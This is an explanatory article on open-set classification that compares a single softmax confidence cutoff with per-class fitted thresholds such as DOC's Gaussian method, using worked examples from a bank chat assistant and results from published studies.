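# Rejecting inputs from unseen classes: per-class fitted thresholds compared with a single softmax cutoff

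## Classifying inputs when some classes were never trained on

Open-set classification is the task of sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes when some inputs belong to none of them. By default, a classifier trained on those classes assigns one of them to every input, including inputs from unseen classes. The usual remedy is to score how well each input fits its best class and reject the input if the score falls below a confidence threshold. The threshold can be a single value for all classes, very often 0.5, or a separate value for each class, estimated from the scores of that class's training examples. The two methods lead to different errors, and which one does better depends partly on how many inputs come from unseen classes.

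A bank's chat assistant might use a classifier trained on three kinds of request (checking a balance, transferring money and reporting a lost card) to choose which procedure to start. If a customer asks whether the bank will raise an overdraft limit, none of these labels fits. A classifier that cannot reject inputs will still pick one, probably the balance enquiry, and the customer will get an answer to a different question. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, call such requests inevitable because most users have only a rough idea of what a system supports.

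A *seen class* has training examples, while an *unseen class* appears only once the classifier is in use. *Rejection* means declining to assign an input to any seen class. All rejected inputs, whatever their subject, form one *rejection class*, so a system with m seen classes has m + 1 possible answers. *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification* (Fei and Liu, 2016) sets up the problem this way for documents. The problem is called open set recognition in computer vision, and out-of-scope or open-intent detection in work on dialogue systems.

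An input is unseen if its true class was not in the training data, however odd or ordinary it looks. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog-or-cat classifier that is shown a fox, which may look a good deal like a dog. A dog in a raincoat looks unusual but still belongs to a trained class. Similarly, a balance enquiry full of typing errors has a right answer, so rejecting it is a mistake.

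### Logits, softmax and sigmoids

A neural classifier ends in a layer that outputs one raw number for each seen class, the *logit* z_i of class i. A higher logit means more evidence for the class, but logits have no fixed scale, so a last function usually turns them into values between 0 and 1. *Softmax* does this for all classes together, dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials:

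p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m))

A *1-vs-rest sigmoid layer* treats each class as its own yes-or-no question and looks at one logit at a time:

s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_i))

Suppose the overdraft request produces the logits −1, −3 and −4.

| | Check balance | Transfer money | Report lost card | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −1 | −3 | −4 | |
| Softmax | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.334 |

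All three logits are negative, so every sigmoid is below 0.5. The softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so the class with the highest logit still gets most of the total. Adding 6 to each logit, which makes them 5, 3 and 2, raises the sigmoids to 0.993, 0.953 and 0.881 but leaves the softmax row unchanged. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards the overall level of the evidence. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) traces much of the trouble that deep networks have with unknown inputs to the "closed nature" of softmax, and its method drops the requirement that the seen classes' probabilities sum to 1.

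*DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017), a much-cited paper on rejection in text classification, says that softmax "does not have the rejection capability". That is a little strong, because a system can reject an input when its largest softmax value, the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), is low. The MSP drops when two or more classes have similar logits, and it reaches its minimum of 1/m when all m logits are equal. It misses the case in the table, where an input fits one class poorly and the others even worse.

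Sigmoids also have a weakness. Shu and colleagues train the sigmoid for class i with that class's examples as positives and the examples of every other seen class as negatives, then add up the log losses of all m sigmoids. Every training input is therefore a positive for exactly one sigmoid, so the network is never trained to give low scores on all of them, though it can produce such an output. An overdraft request could still score 0.9 on the balance sigmoid. The table also simplifies by feeding the same logits to both functions. In practice, softmax and sigmoid networks train on different losses and end up with different logits.

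Both layers are subject to a more general problem, which is that a classifier may assign a class to regions where it has no data. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues called this *open space risk* and defined it as the fraction of the space labeled as a given class that lies far from known training data. An ordinary classifier divides the entire space among the seen classes, so its open space risk is high. A stricter threshold shrinks the accepted regions but may still leave them unbounded.

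### Five outcomes and the measures built on them

| True class of the input | System's output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | That class | Right class |
| Seen | Another seen class | Wrong seen class |
| Seen | Rejection | False rejection |
| Unseen | A seen class | False acceptance |
| Unseen | Rejection | Right rejection |

The *false rejection rate* is the share of seen-class inputs that the system rejects, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of unseen-class inputs that it assigns to a seen class. Larson and colleagues consider false acceptance worse for an assistant, because the user gets a completely wrong response, whereas a fallback message prompts another try or explains what the system can do. That ranking suits most chat, but a customer trying to report a stolen card might find a false rejection worse.

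To illustrate the remaining definitions, suppose the bank has 12 types of request, with 100 test requests of each, and the classifier was trained on three of the types. The 900 test requests of the other nine types are the unseen-class inputs.

| True class | Labelled balance | Labelled transfer | Labelled lost card | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check balance (100) | 90 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Transfer money (100) | 3 | 88 | 1 | 8 |
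| Report lost card (100) | 0 | 1 | 95 | 4 |
| Unseen (900) | 110 | 80 | 20 | 690 |

*Precision* for a class is the fraction of inputs given that label that belong to the class, computed down a column of the confusion matrix. *Recall* is the fraction of the class's inputs that are given its label, computed along a row. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. All three are computed the same way for the rejection class.

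| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check balance | 0.443 | 0.900 | 0.594 |
| Transfer money | 0.509 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Report lost card | 0.819 | 0.950 | 0.880 |
| Rejection | 0.975 | 0.767 | 0.858 |

The classifier almost never confuses one seen class with another, and it finds 90 of the 100 balance enquiries. But more than half of the inputs it labels as balance enquiries are something else, nearly all of them from unseen classes. Each false acceptance lowers precision for the assigned seen class and recall for the rejection class, while each false rejection lowers recall for the seen class and precision for the rejection class. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so it tends to raise seen-class precision and lower seen-class recall. Most of the debate over how to set thresholds is about how much of one to give up for the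 other.

Papers usually summarize the table with one number. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the per-class F1 values, here (0.594 + 0.645 + 0.880 + 0.858) / 4 = 0.744. *Weighted F1* weights each class by its number of test inputs, so rejection gets three quarters of the weight here and the result is 0.820. *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018) reports both because macro-F1 gives the rejection class no more weight than any single seen class, even when few classes are seen and most inputs should be rejected. In its smallest setting, with 25 of 100 classes seen, rejection gets one twenty-sixth of the weight in macro-F1 and three quarters in weighted F1.

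*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) questions why anyone would prefer weighted F1 to plain accuracy, the share of all inputs classified correctly, since accuracy is easier to interpret. In the bank example, accuracy is 963 out of 1,200, or 0.803, which is close to the weighted F1.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the name "macro-F1" is used for two formulas. One averages the F1 values, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes their harmonic mean, which for the bank gives 0.769 instead of 0.744. The second formula never gives a lower figure than the first. The two differ when some classes have higher recall than precision and others the reverse, which is normal with rejection, as the table shows. The gap can approach 0.5 in extreme cases and can change which classifier scores higher, so Opitz and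 Burst recommend averaging the F1 values.

Reporting separate scores for the seen classes and the rejection class is less fragile. *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020) and *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) both report one F1 averaged over the seen classes and another for the rejection class.

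### The hold-out test

Nobody can collect test examples of everything a system may encounter, so researchers simulate unseen classes by leaving some classes of a fully labeled dataset out of training and including them in the test. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) even defines open-set recognition by this procedure, with a model trained on K of N classes and tested on all N.

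Shu and colleagues use a typical setup. One of their datasets, 20 Newsgroups, contains posts to online discussion groups on 20 topics, with about 1,000 documents per topic. They split each class's documents into 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. For the setting with 25% of classes seen, they drew five classes at random, trained only on those and tested on all 20, treating the 15 hidden classes as one rejection class. They computed macro-F1 over the five seen classes and the rejection class, then averaged it across ten random draws. The 50% and 75% settings work the same way, and the 100% setting is ordinary classification. They also left documents from hidden classes out of the validation set, so thresholds can't be tuned on the inputs they are meant to reject.

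Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, still hold out classes at 25%, 50% and 75% and average over five random seeds. Averaging matters because results depend on which classes are seen. In a small experiment by Fei and Liu with only two seen newsgroups, precision on one of them ranged from 0.23 to 0.42, depending on which newsgroup was the other seen class.

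The percentages count classes. They also give the *seen share*, the fraction of test inputs that come from seen classes, but only where all classes are the same size in the test. The 25% setting then means that three inputs in four are of a kind the system never trained on, which would be a strange week at the bank. Scheirer and colleagues proposed a different summary, openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

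Target classes are those the system has to identify. With 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 newsgroups as both training and target classes, openness is about 37%, 18% and 7%. Openness depends only on the number of classes, so it is the same for a service where one request in fifty comes from an unseen class as for one where half do.

Larson and colleagues had crowd workers write requests for 150 supported intents, along with out-of-scope requests in the same style, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The test portion has 30 requests per intent and 1,000 out-of-scope requests, so about 82% of it belongs to supported intents. They object to testing on hidden classes because these form a small set of coherent topics, quite distinct from the training classes, while real users ask for all sorts of things close to what a system does. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) hide classes and also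 add the 1,200 out-of-scope requests from Larson and colleagues' dataset to every test set.

### A score and a threshold rule

Every rejection method in the following sections has two parts, a score and a threshold rule. The *score* is the number the system compares with a threshold. It may be the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest sigmoid output, a logit, or the distance from an input to the centre of a class. The *threshold rule* sets the level at which the system rejects an input. A *global cutoff* is the same for every predicted class, while a *per-class threshold* depends on the class. A *fitted threshold* is a per-class threshold computed from a distribution fitted to the scores of that class's examples, such as the Gaussian used by Shu and colleagues.

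The score and the threshold can be chosen separately. Larson and colleagues point out that thresholding works with any model that outputs a probability, so fitted thresholds can be used on softmax values and a flat 0.5 on sigmoids. The choice of score alone can change the outcome. With the logits in the first table, a cutoff of 0.5 accepts the overdraft request as a balance enquiry under softmax, where the top value is 0.844, but rejects it under sigmoids, where the top value is 0.269.

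Many published comparisons change both the output layer and the rejection threshold at once. Zou and colleagues' main results include a softmax baseline that rejects when the MSP is below 0.5 and, in the next row, DOC with its sigmoid layer and fitted thresholds. Both use the same underlying language model, but a gap between the two rows could come from the sigmoids, the fitted thresholds or both. Zhang and colleagues' results pair the same two methods. To isolate the effect of the threshold, one has to keep the trained network fixed and change only the rejection rule. Shu and colleagues did so by running DOC with and without the Gaussian fit, and *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* does the same on three different networks. All of these experiments use sigmoid scores, so they measure what fitting adds to a sigmoid layer, not what it would add to softmax.

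## A single cutoff on softmax confidence

The simplest rejection rule puts one global cutoff, θ, on the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The system assigns the top class if an input's MSP reaches θ and rejects the input otherwise. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) still write the decision rule for open-set image recognition as one threshold on one score.

### What a cutoff of 0.5 means

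Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so a class with more than half of the total outweighs all the other seen classes together. In terms of logits, the top class k passes a cutoff of 0.5 when

z_k ≥ ln(sum of exp(z_j) over all other classes j)

A sigmoid cutoff of 0.5 requires only that z_k ≥ 0. The softmax condition compares the exponential of the top logit with the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits, and each additional seen class adds a term to that sum.

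Suppose there are five seen classes with logits 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7, 2.7, 1 and 1, which add up to 27.5, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 20.1 / 27.5 = 0.73 and the system accepts the input. Dividing every logit by 2 lowers the MSP to 0.46. Keeping the original logits but adding 45 more seen classes, each with a logit of 0, lowers it to 0.28.

| | MSP | Softmax cutoff 0.5 | Largest sigmoid | Sigmoid cutoff 0.5 |
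|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.73 | accept | 0.95 | accept |
| Same logits divided by 2 | 0.46 | reject | 0.82 | accept |
| Original logits and 45 more at 0 | 0.28 | reject | 0.95 | accept |

The top class is the same in all three rows, and in the third it leads its nearest rival by as much as in the first. If all the other logits are equal, the top one has to lead them by ln(m − 1) to reach an MSP of 0.5, where m is the number of seen classes. The required lead is 1.4 with five classes, 3.9 with 50 and 5.0 with 150. With only two classes, the MSP is always at least 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5 never rejects anything.

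The third row probably exaggerates what happens in practice. Training pushes the right class's probability towards 1 however many classes there are, so a network trained on 50 classes would learn larger gaps between its logits than one trained on five. How much larger depends on the data and the training, and a cutoff of 0.5 may still not be equally strict for both networks.

Dividing the logits by a constant, as in the second row, is known as *temperature scaling*, and the constant is the temperature. It leaves the predicted class unchanged, so two systems can agree on every label and still disagree about which inputs to reject. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a detector that combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input image. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution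 Detection in Neural Networks*, followed its developers' advice and set the temperature to 1,000. At that setting the five-class example has an MSP of 0.2004, barely above the minimum of 0.2, and a cutoff of 0.5 would reject practically every input. The score still carries information, because at high temperatures the MSP is close to

(1/m) × (1 + (top logit − average logit) / temperature)

so ranking inputs by MSP amounts to ranking them by how far the top logit stands above the average. ODIN's developers reported that their method cut false acceptances from 34.7% to 4.3% with 95% of seen-class images accepted. A workable cutoff for it just lies nowhere near 0.5.

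### High scores on unseen inputs

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made the MSP the standard baseline score. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers on images, text and speech, then tested how well the MSP separated seen-class test inputs from unrelated ones. Their main measure was the *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots the acceptance rate for seen-class inputs against the false acceptance rate at every cutoff. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen seen-class input scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

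| Seen classes | Unseen inputs | Mean MSP on unseen inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Random noise | 0.91 | 90% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Characters in printed typefaces | 0.92 | 85% |
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 0.72 | 95% |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | Photographs of scenes | 0.56 | 91% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 0.65 | 75% |
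| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 other subjects | 0.47 | 95% |

The digit classifier gives random noise images an average MSP of 0.91. No MSP exceeds 1, so if a fraction f of these images scored below 0.5, the average could be at most 1 − f/2. This means f is at most 18%, and a cutoff of 0.5 would accept at least four in five noise images as digits. The AUROC is still 90% because real digits usually score even higher, so a useful cutoff exists, but it is close to 1. For the Reuters classifier, which gives stories from unseen classes an average MSP of 0.47, a cutoff near 0.5 might work.

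Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is misleading as a measure of confidence on its own, though it is good at ranking inputs. They never chose a cutoff. They preferred the AUROC partly because it "sidesteps the issue of threshold selection", and most later work on the subject has followed them.

The AUROC does not show which cutoff a deployed system should use, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one model gives all inputs from seen classes a maximum softmax probability (MSP) between 0.97 and 0.99 and all inputs from unseen classes an MSP between 0.80 and 0.90. A second model gives 0.40 to 0.45 for seen classes and 0.20 to 0.30 for unseen ones. Both models have an AUROC of 100%, but with a cutoff of 0.5 the first accepts every input and the second rejects every input.

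Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, note that a perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one cutoff separates inputs from known and unseen classes. The range of cutoffs that work may be tiny. They also object that benchmarks reporting errors at a fixed cutoff often choose a new one for each set of unseen inputs, whereas a deployed system has one cutoff for all inputs. Their own measure averages the false acceptance and false rejection rates over all cutoffs between 0 and 1, so models do better on it when their scores for the two groups lie far apart. It doesn't identify which cutoff to use, and they recommend reporting it alongside the errors at one fixed cutoff.

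### Choosing the number from validation data

A common alternative to 0.5 is a cutoff that accepts 95% of inputs from seen classes. The developer runs the classifier on held-out examples of those classes and sets the cutoff at the value that 5% of their MSPs fall below. With 1,000 validation inputs, that is about the 50th lowest score. The method needs no unseen inputs, and it adapts to the network's temperature and number of classes because the cutoff comes from the network's own scores. The overall false rejection rate should be close to 5%, although the rate may be far higher for some classes and almost zero for others.

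The false acceptance rate can vary widely. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10 and set the cutoff this way. The network accepted 86.0% of photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and churches, as one of its ten classes. In the same kind of test, DeVries and Taylor's 13-layer network, from the same family, accepted 41.9% of a shrunken version of the LSUN photographs. Their network classified about 95% of images from the seen classes correctly, against 80% for Lee and colleagues' network. That may explain much of the difference, although the training recipes also differed.

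Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared this cutoff with one chosen using some inputs from unseen classes. For an ODIN detector for CIFAR-10, they set one cutoff at 95% acceptance and the other where false acceptances and false rejections were equally frequent on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar small photographs in other classes. They then tested both cutoffs on three more datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

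| Cutoff | False rejection | False acceptance, Tiny ImageNet | False acceptance, LSUN | False acceptance, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of seen images | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| Equal error rates on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |

The second cutoff rejects two thirds of the house numbers that the first one missed, but it also rejects nearly one in five images from seen classes. Results under the same cutoff vary widely between unseen collections, so a test on Tiny ImageNet alone would have made the 95% rule look excellent.

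#### Misclassified inputs as stand-ins

When no unseen inputs are available, a classifier's own mistakes can take their place. DeVries and Taylor split a held-out set of seen-class images into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. They then looked for the cutoff that best separates the two, meaning the one that minimizes

½ × (share of correct ones at or below the cutoff) + ½ × (share of wrong ones above it)

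and used that cutoff to reject unseen inputs. The idea is that both mistakes and unseen inputs tend to receive low scores. For the MSP, the cutoff worked nearly as well as one they tuned on real unseen images. Averaging the two error rates on CIFAR-10 gave 11.6% with the tuned cutoff and 11.8% with the stand-ins for one network, 12.4% and 12.5% for a second, and 11.7% and 12.3% for a third. They also trained networks to output a separate confidence value, and there the substitution cost more, for instance 10.9% against 12.7%.

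In all of DeVries and Taylor's tests, the stand-ins gave a higher cutoff than the real unseen images did. A higher cutoff rejects more inputs from both known and unseen classes, which they regard as conservative. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, has since used the method to derive cutoffs for the MSP and other scores, separating a model's correct predictions from its errors on validation data.

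An accurate classifier makes few mistakes, so there may be too few to stand in for inputs from unseen classes. A network with 5% error makes 500 mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images, but only 15 on a bank's validation set of 300 requests. Many misclassified inputs also fall between two seen classes, whereas the overdraft request fitted none of the three and still got an MSP of 0.844.

#### Surrogate unseen inputs and OOSA

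The remaining option is to collect inputs from other classes, pretend they are the unseen ones, and tune the cutoff on them. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, built an evaluation measure around this procedure. They had in mind an engineer who reads tables of AUROC values and still doesn't know which threshold to deploy. Their measure starts from the accuracy at one cutoff:

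accuracy(θ) = α × (share of seen inputs accepted with the right class) + (1 − α) × (share of unseen inputs rejected)

The user chooses the weight α. If α equals the share of seen inputs, the formula gives ordinary accuracy with rejection as an extra class, which was 0.803 for the bank assistant. The engineer picks the θ that maximizes this accuracy on seen validation data plus the surrogate unseen inputs, then freezes it and measures accuracy on a test set with different unseen inputs. This test accuracy is the *Operational Open-Set Accuracy* (OOSA). A method with well-ordered scores can still have a low OOSA if its best cutoff changes from one set of inputs to the next.

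Cruz and colleagues tested the MSP and four other scores on ImageNet, a photo collection, with 1,000 seen classes. Their surrogates were about 9,800 images from similar-looking ImageNet classes outside the 1,000. With one of their two networks, the MSP's OOSA ranged from 0.739 to 0.815 across seven test collections. They then repeated the test with seen validation images from a different set and surrogates from an easier one. The MSP's OOSA changed by 0.01 or less on the six test collections common to both runs.

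The choice of surrogates mattered more for comparing methods. Cruz and colleagues' own score, PostMax, divides the top logit by the size of the network's internal feature vector and converts the result into a probability. It did better than the MSP on every test collection in the main experiment, but worse (0.634 against 0.673) when the easy surrogates were used and the difficult images were the test.

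*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) later dropped the original surrogates because more than 40% of them overlapped with the 1,000 seen classes. A surrogate that shows a seen class should score high, and counting it as unseen leads the system to reject inputs it should accept. *COSTARR* used 10,000 images from another collection instead and reported slightly higher MSP figures with the same network, such as 0.822 instead of 0.815 on pictures of plants.

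*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that surrogate data may be hard to get and may not resemble the unseen inputs that turn up in use. Cruz and colleagues accept much of this. They say the quality of the cutoff depends most on how closely the surrogates resemble real unseen inputs and on the proportion of seen to unseen inputs.

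Holding back some of the known classes is one way to get surrogates from the right domain. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026), a study of identifying people by their veins, leaves some known people out of the enrolled list and treats them as strangers when tuning a single similarity cutoff. It suggests choosing the cutoff that maximizes a criterion such as the AUROC, but the AUROC can't be used this way because it is a single value computed over all cutoffs. The paper's alternative, limiting the false acceptance rate, does determine a cutoff.

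A cutoff that works well in one setting may not work in another. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) calls thresholding simple but brittle because the best threshold depends on the face-matching software, the operating conditions and the people in the pictures, so each deployment needs its own.

### When one cutoff is the best rule

Rejecting inputs whose highest class probability falls below a fixed cutoff is much older than deep learning. C. K. Chow analysed the rule in 1970, and it is optimal under certain conditions.

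Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. If the most probable class has probability p of being right, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer when p is greater than 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, for which the cutoff is 0.8. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for any kind of loss, which is to reject when the expected loss from answering reaches the loss from rejecting.

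Under Chow's rule, a cutoff of 0.5 implies that two rejections are as bad as one wrong answer. That seems to overstate the harm of a rejection for a chat assistant that can ask the customer to rephrase, so the rule would usually suggest a higher cutoff.

The same argument explains why the cutoff need not depend on the class. If a system accepts an input classified as a balance enquiry with probability 0.6 and rejects one classified as a transfer request with probability 0.7, swapping the two decisions would lower the expected number of errors without changing the number of rejections. As long as all errors are equally bad, no set of per-class thresholds can improve on a single cutoff.

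This holds only if the probabilities are exact. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that a single cutoff can fail when they are estimates. Suppose the bank's network inflates its balance scores, so that an output of 0.8 is right only 65% of the time, and deflates its transfer scores, so that 0.6 is right 75% of the time. The bank wants to answer only when it has at least a 70% chance of being right. Any single cutoff high enough to reject the balance enquiry also rejects the transfer request. Separate cutoffs of 0.85 for balance and 0.55 for transfers reject the balance enquiry and accept the transfer request.

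Fumera and colleagues proved that for any rejection rate there are class-related thresholds whose accuracy on accepted inputs is at least as high as that of Chow's rule. Their accuracy can't be lower because setting all the thresholds to the same value reproduces Chow's rule. Class-related thresholds do better when the estimation errors differ between classes. To find the thresholds, they start with values so low that nothing is rejected. At each step they try raising each class's threshold by various amounts and keep the change that raises accuracy most per additional rejection, until they reach the highest rejection rate the user allows. This search may not find the best set of thresholds.

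The experiment used 10,944 pixels from aerial and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with five classes: sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. Per-class thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%, for both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network. However, the thresholds were chosen on the same test pixels used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit the quirks of a test set better than one can, so some of the advantage may come from overfitting.

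Neither Chow's rule nor this experiment involves unseen classes. Every pixel belonged to one of the five crops or soils, so every error mistook one of these for another. In Chow's rule, p is the probability that the top class is right, given that the input belongs to a seen class. Suppose a request has a 45% chance of being a balance enquiry, 3% of being a transfer, 2% of being a lost card and 50% of belonging to an unseen class. A network that knows only the three seen classes, and estimates them perfectly, divides the probability among those three and outputs 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The MSP of 0.90 clears a cutoff of 0.8, although "balance enquiry" is probably wrong. The MSP would still be 0.90 if the chance of an unseen class were zero or 99%, as long as the three seen classes kept the same proportions.

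Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best rule when both kinds of error can occur. It rejects an input x when

a × (1 − MSP) + b × (density of unseen inputs at x / density of seen inputs at x) > c

where a, b and c depend on the costs and on how much the system may reject. The first term covers confusion among seen classes, and with b = 0 the formula reduces to Chow's rule. The second term measures how much more common the input is among unseen classes than among seen ones, and the MSP contains no estimate of it. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that whatever fixed cutoff one chooses for the MSP, there are class probabilities for which it disagrees with the best rule. Using the largest logit instead can fail for the same reason.

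Per-class thresholds don't supply the missing ratio, since the classifier would still label the earlier request as a balance enquiry with a score of 0.90. They can help when the classifier assigns many unseen-class inputs to particular seen classes. In the bank's confusion matrix, 110 of the 210 false acceptances were labelled as balance enquiries and only 20 as lost cards, so a stricter cutoff for balance enquiries alone would have removed errors without rejecting any lost-card reports.

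## Fitting a Gaussian to each class's output probabilities

DOC, Shu and colleagues' text classifier, replaces the single cutoff with one threshold for each seen class. It calculates each threshold from the scores of that class's own training examples, so it needs no real or surrogate examples from unseen classes. Shu and colleagues used a convolutional network, but the calculation uses only the sigmoid outputs, and they note that other kinds of network would also work.

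Shu and colleagues argue for a cutoff above 0.5, so that the boundary is close to the class's own examples. The sigmoid is steepest at a logit of 0, where it outputs 0.5. Training pushes the logits of a class's own examples well above 0 and those of the other seen classes well below it, leaving few examples in between. Inputs from unseen classes were not used in training, and some of them will have logits in that middle range. A cutoff of 0.5 accepts all of those with logits above 0.

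### How DOC sets a threshold

The procedure for class i has five steps:

1. Train the network with its 1-vs-rest sigmoid layer.
2. Run the class's own training examples through the network and keep the output of sigmoid i for each one.
3. Treat these scores as the lower half of a Gaussian with a mean of 1. To supply the upper half, add a mirror point at 2 − p for every score p, so that a score of 0.9 gets a partner at 1.1.
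4. Compute the standard deviation σ_i of the scores and mirror points together.
5. Set the threshold t_i = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ_i).

The multiplier 3 follows a common statistical convention that treats a value more than three standard deviations from the mean as an outlier. DOC rejects a new input if every sigmoid output is below its class's threshold. Otherwise, it assigns the class with the highest sigmoid output.

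The mirror points are not probabilities, and their only job is to complete the bell shape. Since they balance the real scores exactly, the mean of the combined set is always 1, and the standard deviation reduces to

σ_i = √(average of (1 − p)² over the class's training examples)

So σ_i is a typical distance from a perfect score. Suppose the bank's lost-card and balance classes have five training examples each.

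| | Report lost card | Check balance |
|---|---|---|
| Training scores | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.99, 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 |
| Average of (1 − p)² | 0.0028 | 0.0730 |
| σ | 0.053 | 0.270 |
| 1 − 3σ | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Threshold | 0.84 | 0.5 |

A request that scores 0.7 on the lost-card sigmoid and close to 0 on the others is now rejected, but it would still be accepted if the 0.7 were on the balance sigmoid instead. On the logit scale, the lost-card threshold has risen from 0 to about 1.7, and the balance threshold is still 0.

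### When the floor of 0.5 applies

The floor sets the threshold when σ is at least 1/6 (about 0.167), because 1 − 3σ is then 0.5 or less. Since the threshold never falls below 0.5, DOC rejects every input that a flat cutoff of 0.5 would reject on the same network. When both accept an input, they give it the same label, because both choose the highest sigmoid. Fitting can therefore only move some inputs from a seen class into the rejection class, which is why *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* predicts that it will improve rejection and possibly harm the seen classes.

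A few bad training examples are enough to bring a class down to the floor. Suppose a fraction f of a class's examples score 0, perhaps because someone mislabelled them, and all the rest score exactly 1. Then σ = √f and the threshold is 1 − 3√f, or 0.5 if that is lower. A newsgroup in Shu and colleagues' experiments has about 600 training documents, which gives these thresholds:

| Documents scoring 0, out of 600 | σ | Threshold |
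|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.100 | 0.70 |
| 17 | 0.168 | 0.5 |

One bad document in 600 lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.88, and 17 of them, less than 3% of the class, leave the fitting with no effect. The threshold of exactly 1 in the first row would reject nearly everything. Real scores are never all exactly 1, but they can get close if the network has learned its training set very well.

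DOC is therefore strictest on the classes that the network has learned best, and it falls back to 0.5 on the difficult or noisy ones, which may need a higher threshold more. At the bank, the balance class attracted the most false acceptances and the lost-card class the fewest. If balance enquiries also had the widely spread scores in the example above, DOC would leave their threshold at 0.5 and give the lost-card class the strict one. The spread of a class's scores measures how well the network fits that class, but it doesn't measure how many unseen inputs resemble it.

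### Scores that are not Gaussian

Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, and after training they tend to cluster near 1 with a long thin tail of poorly fitted examples, so their distances from 1 don't follow half of a Gaussian. If they did, only 0.27% of a class's examples, about one in 370, would lie more than three standard deviations away, and DOC would reject about that share of each class whenever the threshold was above its floor.

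Suppose 95 of a class's 100 training examples score 1 and the other five score 0.4. Then σ is 0.134 and the threshold is 0.60, so DOC rejects those five. That is 5% of the class's own training examples, almost 20 times the Gaussian figure. As long as the floor doesn't apply, the rejected share can be anything from zero to about 11%, depending on the shape of the tail. It must stay below one ninth because σ² is the average squared distance from 1, and if a ninth of the examples were more than 3σ away, they alone would push that average above σ².

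*Random Forest Calibration* (2025) raises the same objection to Platt scaling, a method for turning a classifier's scores into probabilities. Platt scaling assumes that each class's scores follow a normal distribution. That suited the support vector machines it was made for, whose scores are signed distances from a boundary, but it seems unsuitable for scores confined between 0 and 1. The paper describes an alternative, beta calibration, which assumes a beta distribution. This distribution covers only values between 0 and 1 and can be skewed to fit the data.

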